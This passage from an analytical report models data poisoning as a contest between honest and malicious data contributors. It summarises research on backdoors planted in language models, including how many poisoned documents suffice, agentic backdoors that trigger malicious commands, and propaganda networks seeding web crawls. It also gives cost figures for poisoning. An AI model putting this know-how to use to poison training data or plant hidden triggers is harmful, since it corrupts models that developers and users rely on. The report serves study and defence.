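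They compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same size and training length, testing both on clean text. The outcome was Δ, the relative increase in perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss and so rises as predictions get worse. Δ approximately followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C·r^k

Halder and colleagues write this as Cε^a. Here it is written as Cr^k, where r is again the false share and k replaces their a to avoid confusion with the accuracy function. The estimated k was not a whole number. Both k and C drifted during training, and at the standard training length they were higher in larger models.

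The poisoned and clean models trained on the same number of tokens, so false tokens replaced genuine ones. The experiments therefore changed both h and m, and some of the measured damage may come from the missing genuine text.

A fractional k is surprising because smooth models imply k = 2. The loss on clean data is shaped like a bowl, with the clean model at the bottom. A small false share r pushes the parameters away from the bottom by a distance proportional to r. Because the bowl is flat at the bottom, the loss rises with the square of that distance, and hence with r². Halder and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the training objective varies smoothly with r around a well-defined optimum, so a fractional exponent requires something that is not smooth.

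Their explanation is heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful signal. They work it out for a simplified linear regression, where the probability that an example's size exceeds t is t^(−q), so a smaller q means more extreme examples. The learner limits the influence of any one example by clipping it at a level τ. A low τ throws away genuine signal, while a high τ gives the poison more influence. The best compromise depends on the false share, and the resulting damage depends on how much data there is for each parameter:

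- With few examples per parameter, the total damage is roughly τ^(−q) + r·τ², ignoring constants. The best τ leaves damage proportional to r^(q/(q+2)).
- With ample data for every parameter, the damage is roughly (τ^(−(q−1)) + r·τ)². The best τ leaves damage proportional to r^(2−2/q).

When data are scarce, a false item may affect a parameter that has hardly any genuine examples and dominate it, so the share of false data determines how many parameters are ruined. When data are ample, every parameter has enough genuine examples to dilute the false data, and squaring the diluted effect shrinks it further. For q = 4, the exponents are about 0.67 with scarce data and 1.5 with ample data. The scarce-data exponent is below 1 for every q, and the ample-data exponent exceeds 1 when q is above 2.

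Simulations of the simplified regression matched both exponents. The extension to real language models is more tentative because it rests on several assumptions about training that Halder and colleagues say still need testing. It suggests that k starts near 1 in all models, then falls during training in smaller models and rises above 1 in larger ones.

A malicious contributor's incentives depend heavily on whether k is above or below 1. When k is below 1, the first false items do the most harm. If k is 0.5, for example, ten times as much poison does only about three times the damage. The harm per unit of poison grows without limit as r approaches zero, so some small enough attack does more damage than it costs, however high the fabrication cost. But data items are indivisible, so the first false item has to do more than c_m of damage. It does about C/h^k, which may be less than c_m in a very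 large training set. Halder and colleagues also warn that the power law may change at very small false shares.

If k is 2, ten times as much false data does about 100 times the damage. The first false items do almost no damage, but damage then grows faster than the cost of supplying them. A malicious contributor therefore supplies either a large amount of false data or none, and one with a small budget supplies none. For small attacks, accuracy is not convex in the amount of false data, m, so an equilibrium may again require randomising. The convexity condition holds if k is at most 1.

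The exponent k also determines how much the honest contributor can reduce the damage by diluting the false data. While the false share is small, doubling h roughly halves it. That removes about 75% of the damage if k is 2, but only about 29% if k is 0.5. Adding honest data is therefore least effective when k is low, which is also when small attacks are most tempting.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes planting text in public discussions to make models favour one of two entities. In a model with 65 million parameters, the preference for the promoted entity rose by 3.0 percentage points at a false share of 0.001%, by 9.5 points at 0.01% and by 18.6 points at 0.1%. A hundredfold increase in poison produced about six times the effect, so k was well below 1. Further training on instructions removed about 60% of the shift in this model and more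 than 85% in models about ten to twenty times larger. The experiment measures one planted preference, so overall accuracy may well respond differently.

### Backdoors and the number of false items

For backdoors, the number of false items seems to matter more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and only 0.00016% for the largest.

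Larger models learn more from each example, which could have offset the dilution. To separate the two effects, Souly and colleagues also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of clean data, and the attack worked about equally well. When they fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further on a smaller dataset), raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to the attack.

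The backdoor's success rate b(h, m) is therefore close to a step function of m. In these experiments, it is near zero with 100 poisoned documents and near its maximum with 250, regardless of h. Adding genuine data probably doesn't weaken the backdoor because genuine text almost never contains the trigger, so it provides almost no counterexamples to the association the model learns from the poisoned documents.

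Research from 2026 supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, but the number needed varies widely. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a hidden action in a model with 4 billion parameters. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half the data, and success became common at about 1,000. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found much lower thresholds for a different attack, which trained a small add-on to the model. A reliable backdoor took 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and at most 15 in one with 7 billion. An attacker who doesn't know the threshold has a reason to supply many more poisoned examples than the minimum.

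Genuine data can even help the attacker. In the *SilentCall* experiments, clean examples kept the backdoor conditional on its trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the bad behaviour also appeared without the trigger and became easy to catch.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) reports a stronger version of this effect. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked when 30% were poisoned and vanished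 when all or none were.

They propose that the model cannot learn what triggers the German from the poisoned examples alone. Every poisoned example contains both the task and the name, and the model tends to link the behaviour to the task. Clean examples of the same task without the name rule out the task as the cause, so the model links the behaviour to the name instead. Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in a small image classifier. They trained it on 500 handwritten digits that had a white patch and the false label "7", together with some correctly labelled digits of other kinds. It misread 9.8% of patched test digits as sevens, and 60.5% after they added 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched versions of the poisoned digits.

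In such cases b rises with h, and an honest contributor who responds to a suspected attack by adding more data of the same kind makes the attack worse. However, adding unrelated instruction data weakened the effect, and the German experiment still required a minimum number of poisoned examples.

Other backdoors are much harder to plant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an AI agent run a malicious command whenever it met a rare string of characters. They counted a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. A model with 4 billion parameters did so on 20% of prompts when 0.1% of the training tokens were poisoned, and on 1.4% when 0.0005% were. The smaller amount was still 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish.

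The step function is therefore a poor description of this attack, at least over the range tested. The type of trigger also matters. With an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger instead of a rare string, a false share of 0.1% gave a success rate of about 93%. All of these models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the experiment cannot show whether success depended on the number of poisoned documents or their share.

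Genuine data may also counter poison better if the honest contributor moves last, so that the model trains on them after the poison rather than alongside it. When Souly and colleagues continued training poisoned models on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

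## What genuine and false data cost

So far this report has used invented values for c_h and c_m. Measuring them requires identifying each contributor's expenses and determining which grow with the number of items.

An honest contributor has to gather each item and often label it. They may also need consent from the people the data describe, and they bear the risk that private information leaks. A malicious contributor has to generate false items and get them into the training set, and may lose an account or a website, or pay a penalty, if caught. Rejected items cost money too, so the cost of each false item that gets in is:

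- (generation cost + expected loss if caught) ÷ share of items accepted

With no risk of loss, an item that costs one cent to generate costs ten cents if only one in ten gets in.

### Fixed and marginal costs

Some costs are fixed, meaning that they don't depend on the number of items supplied, unlike the marginal costs c_h and c_m. An honest contributor may have to recruit annotators and test the instructions before collecting any labels, and a malicious one may have to set up websites. These fixed costs affect whether a contributor takes part but not how much they supply, which depends on marginal cost.

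Suppose the most profitable attack would lower accuracy by 10 points and its items would cost 4 points in total. An attacker with a fixed cost of 5 points would gain 1 point overall, and so supplies as many items as an attacker with no fixed cost. With a fixed cost of 7 points, the attacker would lose 1 point, and so supplies no items.

*Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) gives a formula for how much data someone working alone would collect. That person estimates an unknown average from n noisy measurements, each with variance σ² and cost c. The expected squared error is σ²/n, so error plus cost is σ²/n + c·n, which is smallest at n = σ/√c. Cutting c to a quarter of its value doubles the number of measurements.

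Marginal cost can also determine whether a contributor takes part at all if the first few items have no effect. If a backdoor needs 250 documents to work, the attacker must spend 250·c_m before getting any benefit.

With fixed costs, the game is still equivalent to a zero-sum game, because each contributor's fixed cost depends only on their own choice. But fixed costs make the first item of data cost much more than the second, which violates the concavity and convexity conditions, so a pure-strategy equilibrium may not exist.

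Published prices are usually averages that mix fixed and marginal costs. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, reports a cost of $416 for 5,000 human labels, or 8.3 cents each. That total includes a test round and a pilot. If the main round produced all 5,000 labels, the marginal cost was about 6 cents per label.

### What people and machines charge

The table compares the cost of human and machine work on the same kind of item.

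| Item | Human cost | Machine cost | Machine cost as a fraction of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference between two chatbot answers | $1.30 | $0.0102 | 1/127 |
| Preference between two summaries | $1.30 | $0.0194 | 1/67 |
| Sentiment annotation, self-hosted model | about $0.55 | at most $0.0025 | 1/220 or less |
| Sentiment annotation, GPT-5.2 Pro | about $0.55 | about $0.36 | 1/1.5 |
| Hate speech label, GPT-5.2 | $0.083 | $0.0011 | 1/77 |
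| Usefulness of 31 passages for a search query | $2.79 | $0.0007 | 1/4,000 |

The first two rows come from *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026). The machine cost covers writing the two answers and judging which is better. The human cost is an estimate from an older project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 items. It covers only labour; consent and privacy risk would add to it.

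The sentiment figures are from *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), where three crowdworkers annotated each example for a combined £0.41 per example. The gap depends heavily on the choice of model, and the most expensive one nearly closes it. The last row is from *Utility-Focused LLM Annotation for Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which puts the human work at $1.37 million and the computing at $339. The $1.37 million is what about 15 million human judgments would cost at the going rate of 9 cents each.

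Better human work costs more. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, crowdworkers cost 41 cents per example. Local students cost 69 cents but were more accurate than crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) estimates the price of specialist answers from the required qualifications, hourly pay and time per problem. An expert paid $60 an hour who needs 20 minutes would cost $20 per item, far above anything in the table.

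*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* gives no cost figure for language models, on the grounds that the price of using one leaves out part of its full cost, such as energy and environmental damage. That is a fair objection to calling machine annotation cheap for society, but price is the right measure for c_m because a contributor's decision depends on what they themselves pay.

Language model prices are also falling sharply across providers, according to Zhang and colleagues, who quote $2.50 per million input tokens for GPT-5.4 and $0.75 for its smaller version. Output tokens, the text a model writes, can cost much more. GPT-5.2 Pro, for example, costs $21 per million input tokens and $168 per million output tokens.

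None of the machine-made data in the table was deliberately false, so its costs are only a guide to c_m. They are also a guide to c_h, since honest contributors can use the same models. Banerjee and colleagues trained three language models on human or machine-made preferences and measured how often a judge preferred the models' answers to reference answers. At every budget up to $1,000, the machine-made data did at least as well as the human data. But the gains from machine-made data levelled off after a few hundred dollars, while human data kept improving the models. On general helpfulness, $13,000 of human data beat the best machine-made result for two of the three models. An honest contributor can therefore start with cheap machine-made data, but may have to pay for human data to get past a certain accuracy.

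### When the data already exist

Web authors write for their readers, so a developer who scrapes their text pays almost nothing for the writing. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates what it would have cost to pay people to write the training data of 64 language models. The estimated cost was at least ten times the cost of training for every model, and about 300 times for GPT-4.

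For an author whose article is already online, c_h is therefore whatever they lose by letting crawlers copy it, such as advertising or licensing revenue, rather than the cost of writing it. This loss is evidently large enough to change behaviour. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) examined state media in web crawls, which they define to include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Government-controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. They attribute the sharp rise since 2024 to independent publishers blocking crawlers, which controlled outlets did much less. All state media made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, so the effect on a whole training set is small, but it could be considerable on a political topic that few other sites cover.

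### Publishing false text in bulk

The best-known bulk publisher is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites investigations that counted more than 190 sites and over 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimates that the network publishes at least 3 million articles a year. According to ISD, a think tank, the network mostly republishes Telegram posts and articles from Russian state media, so the cost of each article is mainly that of copying it.

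Nobody outside these operations knows what they spend, but one case suggests that a language model can lower the cost of each article. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. In September 2023, the site switched from copying articles to rewriting them with a language model. Its daily output rose to 2.4 times the earlier level, and readers in a survey experiment found the new articles as persuasive as the old ones. If the site's spending stayed the same, its cost per article fell by about 58%. But Wack and colleagues could not observe the spending or rule out other changes at the site.

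The operators seem to have lost little by getting caught. They quickly set up similar sites after the BBC exposed DC Weekly. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked files from a Russian agency. One plan in the files claims 200,000 web pages for a project aimed at Germany and sets a target of "training" six AI platforms a month. A hosting company suspended three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia, but that report gives no sign of any larger loss.

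DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found Pravda content in Common Crawl, a public web archive widely used for training data, along with signs that models had learned from it. The evidence is stronger for Chinese state media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in an open training set closely matched articles that the state had scripted or promoted. That was about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so other people had done much of the distribution for free.

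Waight and colleagues also trained an existing model, Llama 2 13B, on a further 6,400 scripted articles. Its answers in Chinese were then more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. This probably overstates the effect the same articles would have in an ordinary training set, because the model had seen little Chinese before and the articles came late in its training. Scripted articles are not necessarily false, and Waight and colleagues think the influence on models has so far been unintentional.

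Tests of how often chatbots repeat false claims have produced different results. ISD cites studies in which leading models repeated the Pravda network's narratives up to 33% of the time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots with 13 prompts and attributed references to Kremlin-linked sites to a lack of other information rather than manipulation. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports that 5% of the answers in that study repeated disinformation and 8% referred to such sites. But GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that two models repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers on topics without mainstream coverage. The choice of topics probably explains much of the difference. These chatbots can also search the web while answering, so a false answer may not come from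 training data.

Developers can make it harder for false data to get into a training set. The TildeOpen developers excluded the Pravda network's domains from their training data, so the millions of articles on those domains were worthless to the network as a way to influence that model, however little each had cost.

### The $60 estimate

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gives the classic estimate of what it costs to get data accepted into a training set. An attacker could, by that estimate, control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of 408 million captioned images on the web, for about $60 a year, or roughly 40,800 images at 0.15 cents each. The $60 pays for web domains, and one domain can host many images, so adding another image on the same domain costs almost nothing.

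Images that suit a particular attack cost more. Carlini and colleagues simulated an attack to make a model misclassify one chosen picture, and it succeeded 60% of the time with 1,000 images. They selected these images from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total, or up to $1 per image.

The estimate used prices from July 2023. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of ten datasets, and six now follow their advice on integrity checks, which let a downloader detect that an image has changed since it was added to the dataset. But three datasets released after the paper first appeared came out without such checks. The researchers also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already used the attack and found none.

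### From prices to c_m/c_h

Theoretical models make very different assumptions about these costs. Chen and colleagues assume that each genuine measurement costs c and that contributors can fabricate any amount of data for free. The contributors in their model want accuracy and fabricate only to gain access to other people's data. Free fabrication is a reasonable approximation for numbers typed into a spreadsheet, and for the volunteers in the Reddit group that AdNews describes if they enjoy the work, but it is a poor approximation where it is hard to get false data accepted.

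Equal costs make sense if both sides use the same language model and face the same checks. Fabrication can also cost more than collection, for example if genuine data are a by-product of using a phone and false data take deliberate effort. The table game assumes that fabrication costs more, and any model that sets a cost per image for each side, like the one behind the vehicle-photograph experiment, can do the same.

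But in dollars, the fakes in that game were cheaper than the genuine items. They were dearer in points only because the honest contributor valued a point of accuracy five times as much. In general,

c_m/c_h = (price of a false item ÷ price of a genuine item) × (v/w)

where v and w are the values that the honest and malicious contributors place on a point.

If a false preference between chatbot answers costs as much as a machine-made one, Banerjee and colleagues' figures give a rough price ratio of false to genuine data of about 1/130. Across the two tasks and the range of human prices, the ratio ranges from about 1/150 to 1/67. If only one false item in ten gets accepted, 1/130 rises to 1/13. With equal stakes, c_m/c_h equals the price ratio, but if v is 100 times w, a price ratio of 1/130 makes c_m/c_h about 0.77.

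The LAION-400M estimate is even less certain. Dividing 0.15 cents per image by the 8 to 41 cents for a human label gives a ratio between about 1/56 and 1/280, excluding the cost of making the false images. But the genuine images were already online, and their owners paid nothing extra to supply them. If c_h counts only that extra cost, it is close to zero, and fabricating data costs more than supplying genuine data.

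Even an accurate price ratio would be misleading by itself, because a false item and a genuine one don't have equal effects. The first flipped label cancels the effect of about three genuine items. At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, an attacker spends one cent on that label and the honest contributor has to spend $3.90 to undo it, a ratio of about 1/380 rather than 1/130. In Kearns and Li's worst case with a target error of 5%, each false item requires 20 more genuine ones, which would cost $26 at the same prices.

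For backdoors, the price per poisoned document is nearly irrelevant. The 250 poisoned documents in the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model totaled about 416,000 tokens. Writing them would cost about $70 even at GPT-5.2 Pro's rate of $168 per million tokens, so the main expense would be getting them into the training set.

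## Equilibrium between one honest and one malicious contributor

Given an accuracy function and the two costs, one can calculate how much data each side will supply. Two of the functions are simple enough to solve by hand. One sets accuracy equal to the clean share of the training set, and the other sets the model's loss equal to the reciprocal of the effective sample size. The solutions below are derived from these definitions, not taken from a published paper, and the costs are illustrative. In both models the contributors choose simultaneously and know each other's costs. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1 here instead of 0 to 100, so the table game's collection cost of 0.05 points per item becomes 0.0005.

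### When accuracy equals the clean share

If a(h, m) = h/(h+m), the payoffs are:

- honest payoff = h/(h+m) − c_h·h
- malicious payoff = −h/(h+m) − c_m·m

Economists call this contest for shares of the training set a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock. In the simplest version, each player's chance of winning a prize equals their share of the total effort. *Crowdsourcing with Tullock Contests* (Luo, Kanhere and colleagues, 2015) uses such contests to reward people for sensor data from their phones. As in the model here, effort has a constant cost per unit.

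The equilibrium takes five steps:

1. One more genuine item raises accuracy by m/(h+m)². The honest contributor keeps adding items until this gain equals the cost, so m/(h+m)² = c_h.
2. One more false item lowers accuracy by h/(h+m)². The malicious contributor stops when h/(h+m)² = c_m.
3. Adding the two equations gives 1/(h+m) = c_h + c_m. The training set therefore contains 1/(c_h+c_m) items.
4. Putting this total back into steps 2 and 1 gives h = c_m/(c_h+c_m)² and m = c_h/(c_h+c_m)².
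5. Dividing h by the total gives a clean share of c_m/(c_h+c_m).

This is the only equilibrium. Morgan and Várdy (2005) note in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* that uniqueness holds for a wide class of contests that includes this one. It is not an equilibrium for both contributors to supply nothing, because a single genuine item would then give an accuracy of 1, and the attacker would want to outweigh it with malicious data.

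With c_h = 0.0005 and c_m = 0.0007, the honest contributor supplies 486 items and the malicious one 347, so 58% of the data is clean. If the cost of fabrication, c_m, falls to 0.0001, the honest contributor supplies 278 items and the malicious one 1,389, and the clean share falls to 17%. The table keeps c_h at 0.0005 and varies c_m.

| c_m | Genuine items | False items | Clean share | Honest payoff |
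|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 278 | 1,389 | 17% | 0.03 |
| 0.0003 | 469 | 781 | 38% | 0.14 |
| 0.0005 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.0007 | 486 | 347 | 58% | 0.34 |
| 0.0015 | 375 | 125 | 75% | 0.56 |
| 0.0045 | 180 | 20 | 90% | 0.81 |

Honest supply peaks when collecting an item costs the same as fabricating one. If fabrication is much cheaper, false items outnumber honest ones so heavily that one more honest item hardly changes the share. If fabrication costs much more, there is little false data to dilute. A fall in honest supply can therefore mean that the attacker is supplying most of the data or almost none of it, and the curator can't tell which from h alone.

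The two contributors always spend the same amount, because c_h·h = c_m·m. When their unit costs are equal, each spends 0.25, and together they use up half the value of a perfectly accurate model. Doubling both unit costs halves the amount of data each supplies and leaves the clean share unchanged. A rise in c_h alone always reduces the supply of honest data. It also increases the supply of false data while collection is still cheaper than fabrication, because the contest becomes more even.

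*Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) gives formulas for two rivals whose costs rise with the square of their effort. Each rival's effort is highest when the two are evenly matched, just as it is when the cost per item is constant. But a cost advantage has less effect on their shares, because the ratio of efforts depends on the square root of the cost ratio. An attacker with a fivefold advantage would supply 69% of the data instead of 83%.

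### When loss depends on the effective sample size

The share model has no learning curve. The second model adds one. If false items have random labels, the effective sample size is h²/(h+m), as the section on accuracy showed. Let the loss be its reciprocal:

L = (h+m)/h² = 1/h + m/h²

The honest payoff is then −L − c_h·h and the malicious payoff is L − c_m·m, with both costs in units of loss. The solution goes as follows:

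1. One more false item adds 1/h² to the loss, however many false items there already are. If 1/h² is above c_m, the malicious contributor wants to add items without limit. If it is below c_m, they supply none. If the two are equal, any amount is as good as any other.
2. One more genuine item reduces the loss by 1/h² + 2m/h³. The honest contributor stops when this equals c_h.
3. Suppose there is no attack. Step 2 then gives h = 1/√c_h, and a false item would add exactly c_h to the loss. The malicious contributor stays out if c_m is at least c_h, so this is the equilibrium whenever fabrication costs as much as collection or more.
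4. If c_m is below c_h, there has to be an attack. The malicious contributor settles for a limited amount only if 1/h² = c_m, so h = 1/√c_m.
5. Putting this h into step 2 gives c_m + 2m·c_m^1.5 = c_h, and therefore m = (c_h − c_m)/(2c_m^1.5).

The loss is then (c_h+c_m)/(2√c_m), compared with √c_h if there were no attacker. The ratio of the two losses is the arithmetic mean of the costs, (c_h+c_m)/2, divided by their geometric mean, √(c_h·c_m). It is 1 when the costs are equal and grows slowly as they become more unequal.

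With c_h = 0.0001 and no attack, the honest contributor supplies 100 items and the loss is 0.01. With an attacker whose c_m is 0.000025, the honest contributor supplies 200 items, the malicious contributor supplies 300, and the loss rises to 0.0125. The last column below adds the honest contributor's collection costs to the loss.

| c_m | Genuine items | False items | Clean share | Loss | Loss plus collection cost |
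|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 or more | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0.0100 | 0.020 |
| 0.00005 | 141 | 71 | 67% | 0.0106 | 0.025 |
| 0.000025 | 200 | 300 | 40% | 0.0125 | 0.033 |
| 0.00001 | 316 | 1,423 | 18% | 0.0174 | 0.049 |

The loss changes much less than the clean share because the honest contributor supplies more data to offset the attack. In the third row, the honest contributor pays twice as much for data as they would without an attacker and still gets a worse model.

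The attacker does not gain either. Against 200 genuine items, the malicious payoff is 0.0125 − 0.0075 = 0.005, the same as if they supplied nothing. If they could not attack, the honest contributor would supply only 100 items and the malicious payoff would be 0.01. Easy fabrication therefore leaves both sides worse off, as in the table game.

During an attack, honest supply depends on c_m but not on c_h. If c_h falls from 0.0001 to 0.00005 while c_m stays at 0.000025, the honest contributor still supplies 200 items, but the malicious one cuts back from 300 to 100 and the loss falls to 0.0075. Someone who subsidised data collection and judged the subsidy by the number of genuine items would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

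This result is fragile because it relies on the malicious contributor being indifferent between all amounts and happening to choose 300. Real attackers are also limited in how much false data they can make. One who can make at most 100 false items would supply all 100, and the honest contributor would respond with about 152.

Adding a genuine item raises the effective sample size by (h²+2hm)/(h+m)², and adding a false one lowers it by h²/(h+m)². The first effect is 1 + 2m/h times as large as the second. When both contributors choose best responses, this ratio must equal c_h/c_m, whatever learning curve turns effective sample size into loss. The clean share is therefore 2c_m/(c_h+c_m), twice the figure in the share model.

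A realistic learning curve changes the amounts. Suppose loss falls with the 0.28th power of effective sample size, the exponent in the published fit of the Chinchilla law. If fabricating data costs a quarter as much as collecting it, the attack raises honest supply by about 76% instead of 100%, and raises the loss by about 10% instead of 25%.

### Why the two models disagree about cheap fabrication

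When fabricating data already costs less than collecting it, lowering the cost of fabrication further reduces honest supply in the share model but increases it in the sample-size model. The effects differ because false data change the value of the next genuine item differently in each model.

In the share model, the marginal value of an honest item is m/(h+m)². It rises with m while false items are in the minority and falls once they are in the majority. Accuracy cannot go below zero, so when false items greatly outnumber honest ones, the honest contributor has little accuracy left to protect. With c_h = 0.0005, the honest contributor's best response peaks at 500 items when m = 500, then falls to zero at m = 2,000.

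In the sample-size model, the value of the next genuine item is 1/h² + 2m/h³, which keeps rising as m grows. The loss has no upper limit, so a larger attack always leaves more damage for genuine data to repair.

The sample-size model is therefore more plausible for small attacks, where the classifier is still useful and more data would clearly improve it. It can't be right for very large attacks, because the classifier's owner can always stop using it and guess instead, which puts a floor under accuracy. The share model has such a floor, but its accuracy falls much too fast at first. Few real classifiers would lose ten points of accuracy because 10% of their labels were random. A realistic accuracy function would probably combine the two patterns, so honest supply would first rise as fabrication got cheaper and then collapse.

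The price comparisons in the previous section imply a wide range of outcomes. If the two sides have equal stakes and a false item costs 1/130 as much as a genuine one, the clean share is under 1% in the share model and about 1.5% in the sample-size model. In the sample-size model, the honest contributor supplies about 11 times as much data as without an attack and still suffers 5.7 times the loss. But if the honest contributor values accuracy 100 times as much as the attacker values damage, c_m/c_h is about 0.77. The clean share is then 43% in the share model and 87% in the sample-size model, where the attack raises the loss by less than 1%.

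### When the honest contributor would rather quit

In the share model, the honest contributor's payoff is the square of the clean share, which is always above zero, so a contributor with no fixed costs and no alternative always supplies something. Luo and colleagues likewise recommend Tullock contests because even weak players have some chance of winning and so have a reason to enter.

But the honest contributor's payoff can be very small. With c_m = 0.0001 it is about 0.03, so a fixed cost of 0.05, or an alternative worth that much, would make them leave. With c_m = 0.0007 the payoff is 0.34, and they would stay.

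Taken literally, the share model also implies that a classifier trained almost entirely on malicious data is almost always wrong. With two equally common labels, guessing is right half the time, so accuracy might instead be 0.5 + 0.5·h/(h+m). This halves the effect of each item on accuracy, which is equivalent to doubling both contributors' costs. Each contributor then supplies half as much data, and the clean share stays the same.

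In the sample-size model, the honest contributor's loss plus collection cost is (3c_h+c_m)/(2√c_m), which grows without limit as the fabrication cost c_m approaches zero. If they could quit and use another model for free, with a loss of 0.05, then at c_h = 0.0001 they would quit once c_m fell below about 0.0000096, roughly a tenth of c_h. Just above that point they supply about 320 items, more than three times as much as they would with no attacker. As c_m falls, honest supply therefore rises until it suddenly drops to zero, and a curator who watched only the amount of genuine data would get no warning that the contributor was about to quit.

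This assumes that the decision to quit comes first and is final. If the honest contributor quits but can come back, the attacker has no reason to keep supplying false data in the meantime. The honest contributor then returns, and the attack starts again. As in the table game, the only remaining equilibrium involves randomising.

### Deterring the attack by moving first

Suppose the honest contributor supplies data first and the malicious contributor can see it. In the sample-size model with c_h = 0.0001 and c_m = 0.000025, a false item is worth adding only if 1/h² is above 0.000025, which means h is below 200. An honest contributor who supplies 201 items therefore deters the attack completely. The loss is about 0.005, compared with 0.0125 when the contributors move simultaneously, and the honest contributor's total burden falls from 0.0325 to about 0.025.

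They do this with almost exactly the same amount of data as before. In the simultaneous game, 200 genuine items and no attack cannot be an equilibrium, because the honest contributor would cut back to 100 and make an attack worthwhile again. Supplying the data in advance rules out that cut. The malicious contributor's payoff is about 0.005 either way.

If the attacker could make no more than about 75 false items, the honest contributor would do better to supply around 140 items and tolerate the attack than to deter it.

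Complete deterrence also depends on the steep learning curve. With the exponent of 0.28 and the same cost ratio, the honest contributor would need to supply nearly three times their no-attack amount to keep the attacker out, but would choose to supply only about 2.4 times that amount. Moving first would then raise the clean share from 40% to 69% without ending the attack.

The share model gives a more mixed picture. The next table keeps c_h at 0.0005 and compares the possible orders of moves.

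| c_m | Order of moves | Genuine items | False items | Clean share | Honest payoff | Malicious payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0007 | simultaneous | 486 | 347 | 58% | 0.34 | −0.83 |
| 0.0007 | honest first | 700 | 300 | 70% | 0.35 | −0.91 |
| 0.0007 | malicious first | 459 | 255 | 64% | 0.41 | −0.82 |
| 0.0001 | simultaneous | 278 | 1,389 | 17% | 0.03 | −0.31 |
| 0.0001 | honest first | 100 | 900 | 10% | 0.05 | −0.19 |
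| 0.0001 | malicious first | 0 | 2,000 | 0% | 0.00 | −0.20 |

An honest contributor who moves first supplies more than they otherwise would if their cost is lower than the attacker's, and less if it is higher. In the higher-cost case, the attacker then supplies less too. *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (Dixit, 1987) gives the same result for contests in general, with a favourite who can commit in advance putting in more effort than in the simultaneous contest and an underdog putting in less. If c_m is at least twice c_h, the honest contributor deters the attack completely by supplying 1/c_m items.

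*Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) tested this in a laboratory contest. Favourites who moved first did put in more than the simultaneous equilibrium amount, and underdogs often chose the best response to what they saw. The players' total spending was also a larger share of the prize. The share model predicts the same increase when an honest favourite moves first, with combined spending rising from 0.49 to 0.56.

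Moving first is not always better. With c_m = 0.0007, the honest contributor gets 0.41 by waiting for the attack and 0.35 by going first. The malicious contributor also prefers to lead in that case. *More on more efficient rent seeking and strategic behavior in contests* describes a 1993 result by Leininger that if two players can choose when to move, they agree that the weaker one should go first. An honest contributor is the weaker player when fabrication is very cheap, so both sides would prefer the honest contributor to go first with a small contribution. This order benefits both players but harms anyone who relies on the model, since only 10% of the data is then clean.

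All of this requires the second player to see what the first has done. Morgan and Várdy prove that in contests like the share model, the advantage of committing disappears if the second player has to pay anything to look. The second player can work out what a rational first player will do, so has no reason to pay. The first player then can't influence the second player's choice, and chooses the same amount as in the simultaneous game.

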